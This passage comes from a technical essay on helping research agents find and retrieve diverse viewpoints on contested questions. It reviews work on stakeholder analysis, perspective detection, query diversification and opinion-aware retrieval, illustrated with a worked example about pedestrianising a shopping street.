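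The street's traders' association has power, legitimacy and urgency, since it can lobby councillors, speaks for lawful businesses, and has members who would feel any loss of trade at once. A resident who can't reach the pharmacy without a car has legitimacy and urgency but little power. The theory describes whom managers notice, and an agent that copied their priorities would put the traders first and might never get to the resident. The agent needs the list mainly to find the people whom an ordinary search misses. Powerful groups publish more, so an ordinary search already favours them, and ranking the list by power would leave out the same people again.

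*Analyzing who is relevant to engage in environmental decision-making processes* (Reed, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in public consultation. For decades, analysts have sorted stakeholders by their interest in an issue and their influence over it, and have left groups out for scoring low on both. In one review the paper cites, only 44% of stakeholder analyses considered marginalised groups. Reed and colleagues add a third criterion, impact, which covers short- and long-term benefits and harms. People who are strongly affected by a decision can show little interest in it because nobody has told them about it or because the language of the process puts them off. Reed and colleagues would consider every group for inclusion except those that score low on all three criteria.

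Impact seems the right test for which groups an agent should list. Influence is still useful because it helps predict whose documents will be hard to find. A group with high impact and low influence probably needs its own query.

The agent should expect members of the same group to disagree, so it has to find out what they actually argue instead of inferring their viewpoints from a list of groups. For example, some disabled residents may want the street closed completely because they find the traffic dangerous, and a café owner could hold any of the four views.

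### Asking a language model who is missing

A language model can suggest groups in seconds. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that does this during live discussions. It transcribes the conversation and gives GPT-4o the transcript and a short description of the meeting. GPT-4o then invents three people whose perspectives are missing, each with a biography, a job, an income and a political leaning. The prompt specifies at least one person with little interest in the topic. The model then writes what each person would agree with, dispute and find missing, and can draft a question for them to ask an expert.

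Fulay and Roy tried the tool with 19 undergraduates at an assembly on making their campus more sustainable. The participants were all students who had signed up out of interest, so the assembly had no university staff and few people indifferent to the subject. In groups of four or five, they spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts and another half hour using the tool. The people the model invented were often owners of small local businesses or university maintenance staff. Two groups then proposed questions closely resembling the model's about costs to small businesses. The students found the tool useful for raising perspectives they had missed, but they rejected most of its questions, which some found too general.

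The trial had no comparison group, so a facilitator who asked "Who isn't here?" might have done as well. The researchers also did not ask any business owners or maintenance staff whether the invented people resembled them. One student worried that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting real people.

A research agent can avoid much of that danger by searching with only the name of the group, such as "small business owners", and discarding the opinions that the model wrote for it. If the agent kept those opinions without finding a document to support them, the report could include a viewpoint that nobody holds.

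A model's list might leave out groups that write little. In the trial, though, the model named maintenance staff, who probably publish very little about campus sustainability. A model can still list such groups if other people write about them. Disabled people and delivery drivers would probably appear on a model's list for the street, because planners discuss them whenever a city restricts traffic. The model is more likely to miss groups that nobody has described, such as patients who reach a small dialysis clinic by minibus. It could also name the right group but get its views wrong. Fulay and Roy cite research showing that models are worse at predicting the opinions of minorities and sometimes caricature them. A more direct test would be to compare a model's list with the submissions to a real consultation that took place after the model's training.

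### Finding viewpoints in the documents

An agent can also find documents first and then extract the list of viewpoints from them. Stakeholder Suite does this in several steps, starting from a set of documents and a list of actors, which the user can write by hand or generate automatically.

A language model splits each document into paragraphs, replaces words such as "he" and "the project" with names, and marks who is speaking. The software then links each paragraph to the actors who wrote it, speak in it or appear in it. To find topics, it divides the documents into batches, for example by month, uses a model to list the emerging topics in each, groups the results and matches paragraphs to them by embedding similarity. Finally, it runs three kinds of query: arguments for or against the project in each year, arguments made by each actor, and arguments about each topic in each year. For every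 query, it retrieves 25 paragraphs, and a model uses them to write one-sentence arguments with links to their sources. With about 50 actors, eight topics and five years of documents, this produces around 300 arguments.

The three kinds of question partly make up for one another's gaps. An actor missing from the initial list gets no question, but its arguments can still turn up in answers to the questions about a year or a topic. Project teams judged 75% of a sample of about 200 arguments relevant or useful. On a solar project in southern France, the software showed that many objections concerned the lack of public participation rather than solar power itself, a difference that a count of supporters and opponents would have hidden. The users are developers who want to anticipate opposition, so their ratings don't show whether opponents would recognise their views in the results.

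Strictly checking whether the sources support each argument can eliminate viewpoints that have few arguments. Chenene and colleagues used a second model for this check, and in their test it caught 75% of the bad arguments but also rejected 55% of the good ones. If each good argument independently has a 45% chance of passing, a viewpoint with twelve good arguments will almost certainly keep at least one, while a viewpoint with only one has a 55% chance of disappearing. An agent could keep the strict check for most arguments but reread the source before rejecting a viewpoint's only argument.

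The method in *A Community-Based Approach for Stance Distribution and Argument Organization* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) groups arguments by line of reasoning, so it doesn't need a list of actors. It analyses how the sentences in each article depend on one another and keeps the sentences closest to the main claim. It then links sentences from different articles if they share a topic, a key phrase or a named entity, or if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7. An algorithm looks for communities, which are sets of sentences with many links between them, and gives equal weight to link density and agreement in stance. A language model names each community.

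On gun control, one community might contain arguments about the US Constitution and another might contain comparisons between countries, with supporters and opponents in both. In the street example, a community about trade could include a shopkeeper who expects to lose customers and a café owner who expects to gain them. The agent would have to split each community by stance to get viewpoints in the sense used here. Saha and colleagues asked nine crowdworkers to compare the method with two others on five political topics, and the method's score for diversity of viewpoints was the best or joint best on all five.

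The links can be superficial. One community combined school shootings, textbook errors and trade unions, mostly because the sentences were all broadly about education. One version of the method can also lose rare views, because it removes the sentences with the fewest links when the user limits the size of a community. A lone argument about disabled access, in words that no other article uses, would be among the first removed.

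### Leaving the list open

For a local question, it makes sense to combine these methods. The agent could start with consultation records and any survey, ask a model which affected groups these sources leave out, and use clustering to look for arguments that fit none of the entries. It should also expect to change the list as it reads. Fast Track Impact (2019), a guide to stakeholder analysis for researchers, recommends revisiting the analysis regularly to add new stakeholders. Saha and colleagues reject fixed categories altogether, because people's perspectives on a question change with events and context.

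The agent can keep an entry called "none of these" for documents that make a case matching no listed viewpoint. When it files a document there, it writes a one-sentence description of the case and searches for more documents that make it. One document is enough to justify that search, since viewpoint D has only one in the whole pool.

The agent can also estimate whether it has searched enough. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, puts the chance that the next document contains a new viewpoint at about

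$$\frac{\text{number of viewpoints found exactly once}}{\text{number of documents}}$$

In the street's pool, only D appears exactly once, so the estimate is 1/20, or 5%. This assumes the next document comes from the same kind of search. A query aimed at a different group could easily do better, so a low estimate is a reason to try different queries before stopping.

An open list can also fill up with duplicates. Nie and colleagues gave twelve language models passages that combined several arguments, some of them rewordings of the same opinion, and asked how many distinct opinions each passage contained. The best model gave the right number 36.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% for humans. On 47 passages that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the human score suggests that the boundaries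 between opinions are unclear.

Duplicate viewpoints would distort any rule that treats entries equally. To avoid this, before adding a viewpoint, the agent could check whether people who hold it would accept a document written for an existing one, and vice versa. If both groups would, it should merge the two viewpoints. C and D stay separate because a document about deliveries doesn't address the concern of someone who needs to park near the pharmacy.

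### Recognising a viewpoint in a document

Once it has a list of viewpoints, the agent must label the documents. Stance detection, the older method, classifies a text as for, against or neutral. That may be enough for a rule that reserves places for each side, but it gives A, C and D the same label. Perspective detection checks whether a given document contains a given viewpoint. A document can match several viewpoints, as the one about disabled access should match both C and D.

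Chen and Choi measured how well this works. They labelled 542 pairs of a perspective and a 100-word passage by hand, and 16.8% of the pairs were matches. Two people labelled 176 of the pairs and agreed on 85.2%. That sounds high, but with so few matches they would have agreed on about two-thirds by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The result was 0.56, usually considered moderate.

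Accuracy is misleading for the same reason. A detector that always answered "no" would be right 83.2% of the time and never find anything. The F1 score is more informative because it combines precision (how many of the detector's matches are real) with recall (how many of the real matches it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored 67.8 with one example in its prompt, and the second human scored 65.8 on the smaller set. For the benchmark itself, Chen and Choi used a smaller, cheaper model that scored 62.2. So in 2024 a detector could already match one person's labels about as closely as another person did. Much of the remaining difficulty seems to be in deciding when a document contains a viewpoint. If an article mentions in passing that a wheelchair user objected to the closure, readers could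 reasonably disagree about whether it contains D. When choosing sources, it makes sense to be stricter and require that the document give the reason, not just mention the group.

Nie and colleagues later tested finer distinctions by giving models a text of about 100 words and asking which of a topic's listed opinions it expressed. The best model chose the right opinion 85.4% of the time and humans 90.6%. The same model put the text on the right side of the debate 95.0% of the time, so most of its errors were choosing another opinion on the correct side. In one example, an argument that trophy hunting pays for conservation was easy to confuse with an argument that it benefits local communities. Viewpoints C and D in the street example are at least as similar. The test is probably easier than labelling web pages, because GPT-4o wrote each text to express a single opinion from the list.

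Models also had trouble with texts in which the writer concedes a point before arguing the other way. Nie and colleagues asked models for the overall stance of passages that combined several arguments, and found this pattern in 20 of the 34 passages that every model got wrong. If someone writes a letter praising cleaner air for two paragraphs and then opposes the closure, a model could label the letter as supporting it.

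Errors in stance labels can also favour one side. When Chenene and colleagues tested such labels for named actors' arguments about one energy project, the F1 score was 94 for opponents and 63 for supporters. An agent that used those labels to balance its sources would be much better at finding opponents' arguments than supporters'.

*Perspective Dial* (2025) builds a measure from example texts with contrasting perspectives on the same topic, which suits a question with two clearly opposed viewpoints better than one with four. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether models' answers keep to a requested perspective. A strong general model is also the simplest judge for a research agent, but the agent's developers should still check a sample of its judgements by hand, including as many examples of rare viewpoints as they can find.

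### Ratings of whole outlets

Looking up a document's outlet takes much less work. AllSides, for example, sorts US news sources into left, centre and right, and an agent could try to balance its sources by picking some from each.

A rating describes an outlet's general leaning, but the agent needs to identify the position taken in a particular article. The same newspaper may publish a report that quotes both sides, an editorial, and a guest column opposing the editorial. If 70% of an outlet's articles on a subject lean left, labelling them all "left" mislabels the other 30%.

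A label can be correct for an article as a whole but wrong for some of its sentences. Saha and colleagues give every sentence the label of its article and acknowledge that this may oversimplify. In one of their examples, a sentence counts as a left-wing argument although it only reports that a court had upheld a ban on gun sales to medical-marijuana users. Outlet ratings are even coarser because they apply one label to thousands of articles.

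Left, right and centre are the wrong categories for the street question. A left-wing paper might support A for the sake of the climate or B because shop workers could lose their jobs, while a conservative paper might support B on behalf of traders or A because its readers want a quieter town centre. C and D don't belong to either side. An agent could choose two articles from left-wing outlets, two from right-wing outlets and one from the centre, and find that all five argue for A or B. Outlet ratings are more useful for questions about party politics, or as a warning that nearly all the sources come from one part of the press.

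### What a 10% labelling error does

Suppose a detector is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the viewpoint is present. If a viewpoint's true share of the documents is $p$, the hit rate is $h$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, its apparent share is

$$p' = h\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

In the street's pool, D has a true share of 5%. With $h=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, its apparent share is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%, nearly three times the true share. The table compares this with a detector that gives each document exactly one label and mislabels 10% of documents, with the errors spread evenly over the other three viewpoints. For simplicity, each document contains only one viewpoint.

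| Viewpoint | True share | Apparent share with a yes-or-no check for each viewpoint | Apparent share with one label per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| D | 5% | 14% | 8% |

The error barely changes A's share under the yes-or-no check, but it makes D look much more common, because only one of the 20 documents is really D and the detector can mistake any of the other 19 for it. On average, the detector would flag 2.8 documents as D, and 0.9 of those would be correct. If the agent picked one flagged document to represent disabled access, it would be wrong about two times in three but would still record D as covered.

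Errors can also remove a small viewpoint entirely. A detector that labels uncertain cases A would have few false alarms for D. If it missed 10% of D documents, D's average apparent share would fall only to 4.5%, but a pool with a single D document would lose the viewpoint one time in ten.

If the developers have measured the detector's error rates on documents labelled by hand, the agent can correct the share by solving the equation for $p$:

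$$p=\frac{p'-f}{h-f}=\frac{0.14-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.05$$

This gives the true 5% on average, though an estimate from only 20 documents would be very rough. It also can't identify the one document that is really about disabled access. For that, the agent has to open the two or three flagged documents and check each for a passage that makes the case. If none does, it should reread the documents it labelled A or C, where a mislabelled D document is most likely to be.

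## Writing searches that reach different viewpoints

If none of the 20 documents about the street makes the case for disabled access, the agent has to search again. The wording of the new query affects which viewpoints it finds, because a retriever ranks documents by their similarity to the query, and most queries are closer to some viewpoints than to others. The agent can send one general query and rely on the results to vary, or it can write a separate query for each viewpoint on its list. In experiments so far, separate queries have worked better, provided that each one states a viewpoint rather than just rewording the question.

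### Splitting one query into several

Search researchers first met this problem with short keyword queries. "Penguins" is ambiguous because it could mean the birds or the Pittsburgh ice hockey team. It is also many-sided, because someone interested in the birds might want to know about their habitat or their life cycle. In *IntenT5*, MacAvaney, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) ran the query through a neural ranking model and found that the first result about hockey ranked 158th.

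The usual remedy is query-intent diversification. The system identifies several things the user might be looking for, called intents, writes a sub-query for each, and draws results from all of them. Some early systems took the intents from hand-made subject categories. Large search engines could instead use their query logs, which record what people type after searching for "penguins". Companies keep these logs private, so academic researchers mostly relied on the search suggestions the big engines display.

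MacAvaney and colleagues replaced query logs with a language model. They trained it on a public collection of queries to predict the words people add to a short query, such as "adaptations" or "hockey game" after "penguins". Their method, IntenT5, keeps the most probable additions, scores every candidate document against each one, and combines the scores. On six standard test sets, the results were about as varied as those based on a commercial engine's suggestions, and sometimes more so. The gains were largest for queries rare or absent in the training data, and the method helped more with many-sided queries than with ambiguous ones.

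IntenT5 can't recover a viewpoint that the first search missed, because it only re-scores the documents that search returned. A research agent can avoid this by sending each sub-query to the search engine separately. IntenT5's intents also fit contested questions poorly, because they come from common searches, which may have little to do with what people argue about. For example, people who search for the name of a shopping street probably want opening hours, parking or bus routes. The agent should therefore base its sub-queries on its list of viewpoints.

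### Turning the list into search terms

The table gives two queries for each viewpoint. The plain query describes the subject, and the other uses words that people who hold the viewpoint might choose. The agent would add the name of the street or city to each query.

| Viewpoint | Plain query | Query in the holders' own words |
|---|---|---|
| A: close it, for air and safety | health and safety benefits of closing a shopping street to cars | parents petition traffic fumes school run high street |
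| B: keep it open, because trade would suffer | business objections to pedestrianisation | traders say closure will kill passing trade |
| C: close it, but allow delivery hours | delivery access hours in pedestrian zones | courier nowhere to unload van fined loading ban |
| D: close it, but allow access for disabled people | disabled access to pedestrianised streets | Blue Badge bays gone can't get to pharmacy |

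A Blue Badge is the UK's parking permit for disabled people, so the last query suits only a British city. The plain queries for C and D would mostly find planning guidance and council reports, while the others are more likely to find a courier's forum post or a resident's letter. The agent can also pick up vocabulary from its results. If a consultation response about disabled access mentions "drop-off points", the agent can use that phrase in its next query.

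It also helps to name the viewpoint in the query. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight dense retrievers, which rank passages by embedding similarity. All eight scored passages higher when they named an answer the underlying model already considered likely than when they supported a valid alternative. The pattern held when the passages differed only in the answer, and even when the passage with the likely answer stated the wrong relationship. The tests used simple facts, but something similar could happen with opinions. A search for "objections to closing the street" might return many pages about lost trade, the most familiar objection, and miss the page about parking near the pharmacy.

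Searching in a group's own language can also make the results worse. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, rewrote 4,999 health questions from mainstream American English to include features of African American Language, then searched a collection of 112,165 doctors' replies. All six retrievers they tested ranked the right reply lower for the rewritten questions. This suggests that the two columns of the table suit different searches. Colloquial queries may find what members of a group have written, but plain queries are safer for finding what doctors, planners or charities have written about the group.

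Two queries for each of four viewpoints, plus a neutral one, make nine searches, which is more than some agents run. Search-o1 runs about three searches per question, too few to search for four viewpoints separately. When searches are limited, the agent should run one query for each viewpoint before running a second for any of them, then use the remaining searches for the viewpoints with the fewest documents.

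Targeted searches change the mix of documents in the pool, so the agent should record which query found each one. If it has no poll and needs a rough idea of how often each viewpoint appears in print, it should count only the documents from the neutral search.

### How much a single search misses

Chen and Choi measured how often one search is enough. On their benchmark, BERDS, a search succeeds only if its top five documents cover every viewpoint listed for the question, or five of them if the list is longer. Under this rule, the street example's top five, with four documents for A and one for B, would score zero, just like five documents for A.

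They searched three collections, all divided into 100-word passages: Wikipedia, Sphere (a large snapshot of the web), and the top hundred pages Google returned for each question. The table shows the best retriever's success rate, averaged over the benchmark's three sources of questions. The last column shows how often every viewpoint appeared in a much larger pool, which combined the top 100 passages from each of the other retrievers.

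| Collection | Passages | Best retriever, top five | Pooled top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 22 million | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| Sphere | 906 million | 39.5% | 89.2% |
| Google results | about 4,500 per question | 35.4% | 81.0% |

NV-Embed-v2 was the best retriever on all three collections, and it led a standard ranking of embedding models when Chen and Choi ran their tests in 2024. Most of its results were relevant. On Sphere, 67% of its top five passages contained at least one of the listed viewpoints, so the main problem was that the passages repeated one another's views.

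The pooled figures are probably too high. The published scores of the benchmark's viewpoint detector imply that it wrongly matched about 7% of the passages that didn't contain the viewpoint. At that rate, 100 irrelevant passages would almost always produce at least one false match, and every collection would score close to 100%. Wikipedia scored only 62.7%, so the error rate must have been much lower across most of the pool, but false matches could still account for some of the 89%.

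Even so, the gap between 40% and 89% shows that results on the web were limited mainly by retrieval rather than by a lack of relevant passages. This may not hold for a viewpoint like D. Most BERDS questions require only a passage on each side of a national debate, which the web is much more likely to contain than a page about one street's disabled parking.

Chen and Choi then had GPT-4 write several viewpoints on each question, without seeing the benchmark's list, and used each viewpoint as a search query. The system took the top document for each query, then the second document for each, and so on, skipping duplicates, until it had five documents. This raised the success rate in six of eight combinations of retriever and collection. With the Contriever retriever on Sphere, for example, the rate rose from 30.6% to 33.7%.

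One of the two failures was a retriever that already did badly on web pages. The other was Contriever on the Google collection, where the rate fell from 26.4% to 24.8%. In that collection, the new queries could retrieve only from the hundred pages that Google had returned for the original question. An agent would send the new queries to Google itself and could find pages that the first search missed, so the experiment may understate the benefit.

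Later work has used newer retrievers and more viewpoints per question. Song, Kim and Kim (2026), in *MULTI3IR*, collected 104,916 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, each with about five "perspectives" drawn from the answers. When they searched with the question alone, three recent retrievers found a supporting document for only 22% to 29% of the perspectives in the top ten results, which clustered around one perspective. When they searched with descriptions of the perspectives instead, the same retrievers found one for 44% to 57%, so better queries can retrieve some of the documents they had missed.

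Guessing the right queries was harder. Song and colleagues trained a small language model to write the descriptions, using five queries per question. Coverage in the top ten rose from 21.8% to 25.8% for one retriever, barely changed for another, and fell from 28.8% to 22.1% for the third. GPT-4 may have done better in Chen and Choi's test because it was a much larger model, or because the two sides of a yes-or-no question are easier to guess. Also, many of the perspectives in *MULTI3IR* are parts of an explanation rather than positions in a dispute. For the question of why so few foods are blue, one perspective is the rarity of blue pigments and another is how people perceive blue food.

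Song and colleagues got better results by changing the retriever. Their method, SPIN, adds five small learned vectors to the retriever's internal representation of a question, producing five versions of the query that point in different directions. Coverage in the top ten results rose to between 34% and 38%. An agent that uses a commercial search engine can't do this because it has no access to the engine's internals.

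Song and colleagues report that, without SPIN, the newer retrievers found between 54% and 79% of the viewpoints in their top five results on part of BERDS. These figures aren't comparable with Chen and Choi's 40%, because they average the share of viewpoints found for each question. A search that finds one side of a two-sided question scores 50% on this measure and zero on Chen and Choi's.

### Queries that favour one side

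Search results also depend on which side the query seems to take. Chen and Choi studied questions with one supporting and one opposing viewpoint. With every retriever they tested, when the top five passages covered only one side, it was usually the supporting side. So a neutral-sounding query such as "should the city close the street to cars" may well return more arguments for the closure than against it.

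They then replaced the question with a statement. To measure the slant of the results, they used

$$\Delta=\frac{p-n}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of retrieved documents that contain the supporting viewpoint and $n$ the share that contain the opposing one. If ten documents out of a hundred support the proposal and six oppose it, $\Delta$ is 0.4. On Wikipedia, searching with the supporting statement raised $\Delta$ for every retriever, and searching with the opposing statement lowered it. Chen and Choi call this "retriever sycophancy", but it follows from ranking by similarity. A sentence saying that the closure will ruin local shops resembles other sentences that say so.

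Subtler cues have the same effect. Tang and colleagues wrote 3,723 pairs of questions about news stories, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, with the same topic and framing. For a story about raising the US minimum wage, one question asked whether the rise was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the other whether it would distribute job losses unfairly. The collection had equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles. All six retrievers returned articles that leaned the same way as the question, in both the top five results and the top hundred. This pattern largely remained after Tang and colleagues controlled for shared vocabulary, and it also appeared with real questions from Reddit.

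The effect of query wording varies more across live search engines. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) compared neutral and negative queries on LGBTIQ+ topics in Germany, France and the UK. Negative wording moved the results noticeably to the right on Mojeek and Yandex, but only slightly on Google and Bing. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) examined Google and Bing before the 2024 US election. Republican queries reduced the odds of a left-leaning news source by 12% on Bing but had no such effect on Google. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) reports that right-leaning queries drew more partisan sources than neutral or left-leaning ones, though Google tended towards centrist outlets.

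An agent that uses Google may therefore get less variety from changing a query's tone than the retriever experiments suggest. It should put the viewpoint in the query instead. However, these audits rated whole outlets, so they could have missed changes in the views expressed on individual pages.

An agent can usefully slant its own queries by searching for both "pedestrianisation good for shops" and "pedestrianisation bad for shops" and keeping both sets of results. A slant carried over from the user's question is harmful, so if someone asks why the council is destroying the high street, the agent should restate the question neutrally before planning any searches.

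The neutral version should also go to the model that writes the report. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in positive or negative terms, such as whether it was safe or dangerous. Two answers to the same positive question agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative. The difference is small, but it can't come from retrieval, because the documents were identical.

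### Agents that search from several angles

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (2024) presents STORM, a system that researches a topic before drafting an encyclopedia article. STORM looks at Wikipedia articles on related topics to find perspectives for covering the subject. For each perspective, it simulates a conversation in which one model, as a Wikipedia writer, asks questions and another, as an expert, answers them from online sources. It then uses the conversations to plan the article.

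In the street example, articles about pedestrian zones in other cities might suggest the perspectives of a transport planner and a retail economist. During a conversation, the planner's questions can become more specific, moving from access in general to where delivery vans would stop. But STORM's perspectives come from Wikipedia, which had by far the lowest coverage of the three collections in BERDS. The expert also relies on sources that the system treats as trustworthy, and these might not include a courier's post. An agent could keep the conversations and replace STORM's perspectives with the viewpoints on its own list.

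An agent can also avoid dropping a viewpoint by running separate searches for it. In *AgentDisCo* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one model drafts an outline of the report while another looks for gaps in it. The second model lists the key points the report should cover and writes a separate set of queries for each. If the agent treated every viewpoint as a key point, it would keep searching for each one until the outline contained a source for it.

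*DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) describes an agent that explicitly looks for different viewpoints. After its first answer, the agent lists the viewpoints covered so far, names one it hasn't covered, writes a query for it, searches the open web and writes a new answer from the results. It repeats this for several rounds, keeping a memory of earlier viewpoints and documents. The answers were about twice as varied as those from asking the model directly, with almost no loss of quality. Hu and colleagues measured variety across several answers to the same question, so a single report might gain less. They also found that giving an ordinary system more varied documents didn't by itself make its answers more varied.

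### Varied queries and varied viewpoints

Most research on query variety aims to find one correct answer more often, rather than to reach different viewpoints. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (Murali, Coelho et al., 2026) studies agents that run several independent searches for the same fact. These searches often begin with nearly identical queries, retrieve the same documents and fail together. In one example, all four searches for a NASA grant number started with the same query and found the same wrong number.

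Their solution, DivInit, changes only the first query. The model proposes 16 queries in one go, and the system picks the four that differ most and starts a search from each. The measure of difference is the Jaccard distance between the sets of words in two queries:

$$d(a,b)=1-\frac{|a\cap b|}{|a\cup b|}$$

The difference in wording between queries is scored from 0, if they use the same words, to 1, if they have none in common. On questions that require several facts, varying the first queries raised the chance that at least one of the four searches succeeded by five to seven percentage points on average for most of the models tested. With the largest Qwen model in the test, the chance rose from 38.6% to 46.0%. Varying the later queries in the same way brought little further benefit, because searches that began with different queries mostly remained different.

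This could help with a contested question too, since a search that begins with couriers will probably stay closer to couriers' concerns. But Murali and colleagues didn't measure viewpoints, and searches with different words can still favour the same view. "Pedestrianised street air quality benefits" and "traffic ban cuts child asthma" share no words, so their distance is 1, but both would find documents for A. "Shops benefit from closing street to cars" and "shops suffer from closing street to cars" express opposite views, but their distance is only 0.25. DivInit would therefore choose the first pair over the second.

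Comparing meanings instead of words solves part of this. Wonnink (2026), in *Improving Completeness in Deep Research Agents through Targeted Enrichment*, a master's thesis in the proceedings of the TREC 2025 search evaluation, describes an agent called HERO that chooses its queries with a mathematical guarantee. A language model proposes a set of queries $V$, and HERO looks for a smaller set $Q$ with a high value of

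$$f(Q)=\sum_{j\in V}\max\Big(\alpha\,\text{sim}(e_0,e_j),\ \max_{i\in Q}\text{sim}(e_i,e_j)\Big)$$

Here $e_j$ is the embedding of query $j$, $e_0$ is the embedding of the user's question, and $\alpha$ is a weight that Wonnink set at 0.6. Each proposed query adds its similarity to the nearest chosen query, so a good choice leaves no proposal far from a query the agent will run. The $\alpha$ term gives partial credit for proposals close to the original question, which reduces the gain from running them.

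HERO builds the set by repeatedly adding the query that raises $f$ the most. For functions of this kind, a classic theorem guarantees that this method reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible value.

Suppose the model proposes 12 queries about the street: eight about air and safety, three about trade and one about disabled access. Let the similarity be 0.9 between queries on the same subject and 0.6 between queries on different subjects, and ignore the $\alpha$ term, which would make no difference here. HERO would first choose a query about air and safety, because it is similar to so many others. Adding a query about trade would then raise the score by 1.0. After that, the query about disabled access would add 0.4, while a second query about air and safety would add only 0.1. Three searches would therefore cover all three subjects.

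If the model had proposed no query about disabled access, HERO could not have chosen one. The guarantee covers only the proposed queries, not the viewpoints that people hold. The practical benefit is also uncertain. In a test on 20 questions, reports included 66.0% of the expected key points with this method and 60.7% when HERO chose at random from the same proposals. Scores varied widely across questions, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, so 20 questions are too few to establish a five-point difference.

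HERO also shows that varied queries may do little for balance. When asked whether the death penalty should be legal, it wrote a report that supported all seven of the expected points against it and contradicted four of the eight in favour. When asked why the death penalty should be allowed, it supported ten of the twelve points in favour and contradicted two of the four against. Across all the questions, HERO contradicted 3.4% of the points that opposed the question's framing, compared with 1.5% of those that were neutral or supportive. A language model still rated its reports 8.9 out of 10 for balance. The thesis doesn't separate the effect of the queries from that of the writing, but the queries clearly weren't enough to stop the reports from favouring different sides depending on how the question was worded.

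Methods for varying queries on factual tasks are therefore a useful starting point but a weak substitute for a list of viewpoints. An agent could combine the two by having the model propose several queries for each viewpoint and then applying DivInit or Wonnink's method within each group. Every viewpoint would get at least one search, and the method would only have to prevent similar queries within a group.

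### Adding opinion labels to the documents

The owner of a collection can also make its viewpoints easier to find by changing the index, the stored version of the documents that a retriever searches. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) do this in Opinion-Aware RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), a system they describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. They argue that most retrieval research assumes a single right answer. More evidence should narrow the range of answers to a factual question, but for a question about opinion, it should give a more accurate picture of how people disagree.

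Before documents are indexed, a language model reads each one and identifies the topics on which the document gives an opinion. The system then splits the document into one entry per topic and labels each entry. Some labels describe the opinion, including whether it is positive or negative, how strong it is and what emotion it expresses. Others describe the author, such as the size of a seller's business. A hotel review that praises the pool and complains about the food becomes two entries, so a search about the food can find the complaint without the praise affecting the match.

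Agrawal and colleagues state the goal as a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}=W_2(P_{\text{pop}},P_{\text{ret}})+\alpha\,W_2(P_{\text{pop}},P_{\text{reader}})+\beta\,\max_g \Delta_g$$

The first term compares the distribution of opinions in the population with that in the retrieved documents. The second compares the population's opinions with those a reader of the final answer would think people hold. The third covers the demographic group whose opinions the retrieved documents represent worst. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third terms. No current retriever can minimise this objective directly, and the labels approximate only the first term.

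$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it would take to turn one distribution into another. Imagine each distribution as piles of earth along a line. The work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the work under the cheapest plan. In its simplest form,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_m \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,|x_i-x_j|$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the share moved from position $x_i$ to position $x_j$. The version in the objective, $W_2$, squares the distances and takes the square root of the total, so long moves count for more.

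In the street example, opposition to the closure is at position 0, closure with exemptions at 1 and full closure at 2. The poll has 28%, 20% and 52% at these positions, and the retriever's top five has 20%, 0% and 80%. Matching the poll with the least movement requires shifting 20% of the total by one step, from full closure to exemptions, and 8% by two steps, from full closure to opposition. The distance is therefore 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36. Selecting three A documents, one B document and the D document reduces it to 0.16.

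The measure counts replacing a supporter with an opponent as a bigger error than replacing a supporter with someone who wants exemptions, whereas a simple count of mismatches would treat the two errors as equal. But the score depends on the scale. C and D have the same position on this one, so the score would be the same if C replaced D, and it would not show that disabled access was missing.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the system on more than 10,000 documents from a forum for online sellers and on 6,256 reviews of three hotels. They retrieved 20 documents per question and measured the $W_1$ distance between the sentiment in those documents and in the whole collection. The distance was lower than with an ordinary index, by 18% for the forum and by 24%, 40% and 48% for the three hotels. They also showed five of their colleagues 48 pairs of answers about the forum without saying which system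 wrote which. These colleagues preferred the new system's answer in 79.2% of the pairs, though with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from 65.0% to 89.5%. Their preference also doesn't show that readers got a more accurate idea of what sellers thought.

Agrawal and colleagues included only topics on which opinion was clearly divided, which probably helped their results, and they acknowledge that this may overstate the gains. The labels may matter less than splitting the documents. When they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify the topics, splitting the documents without adding opinion labels led to a wider range of sentiment in the retrieved opinions than splitting them with labels, but with a Mistral model, the labels gave the wider range.

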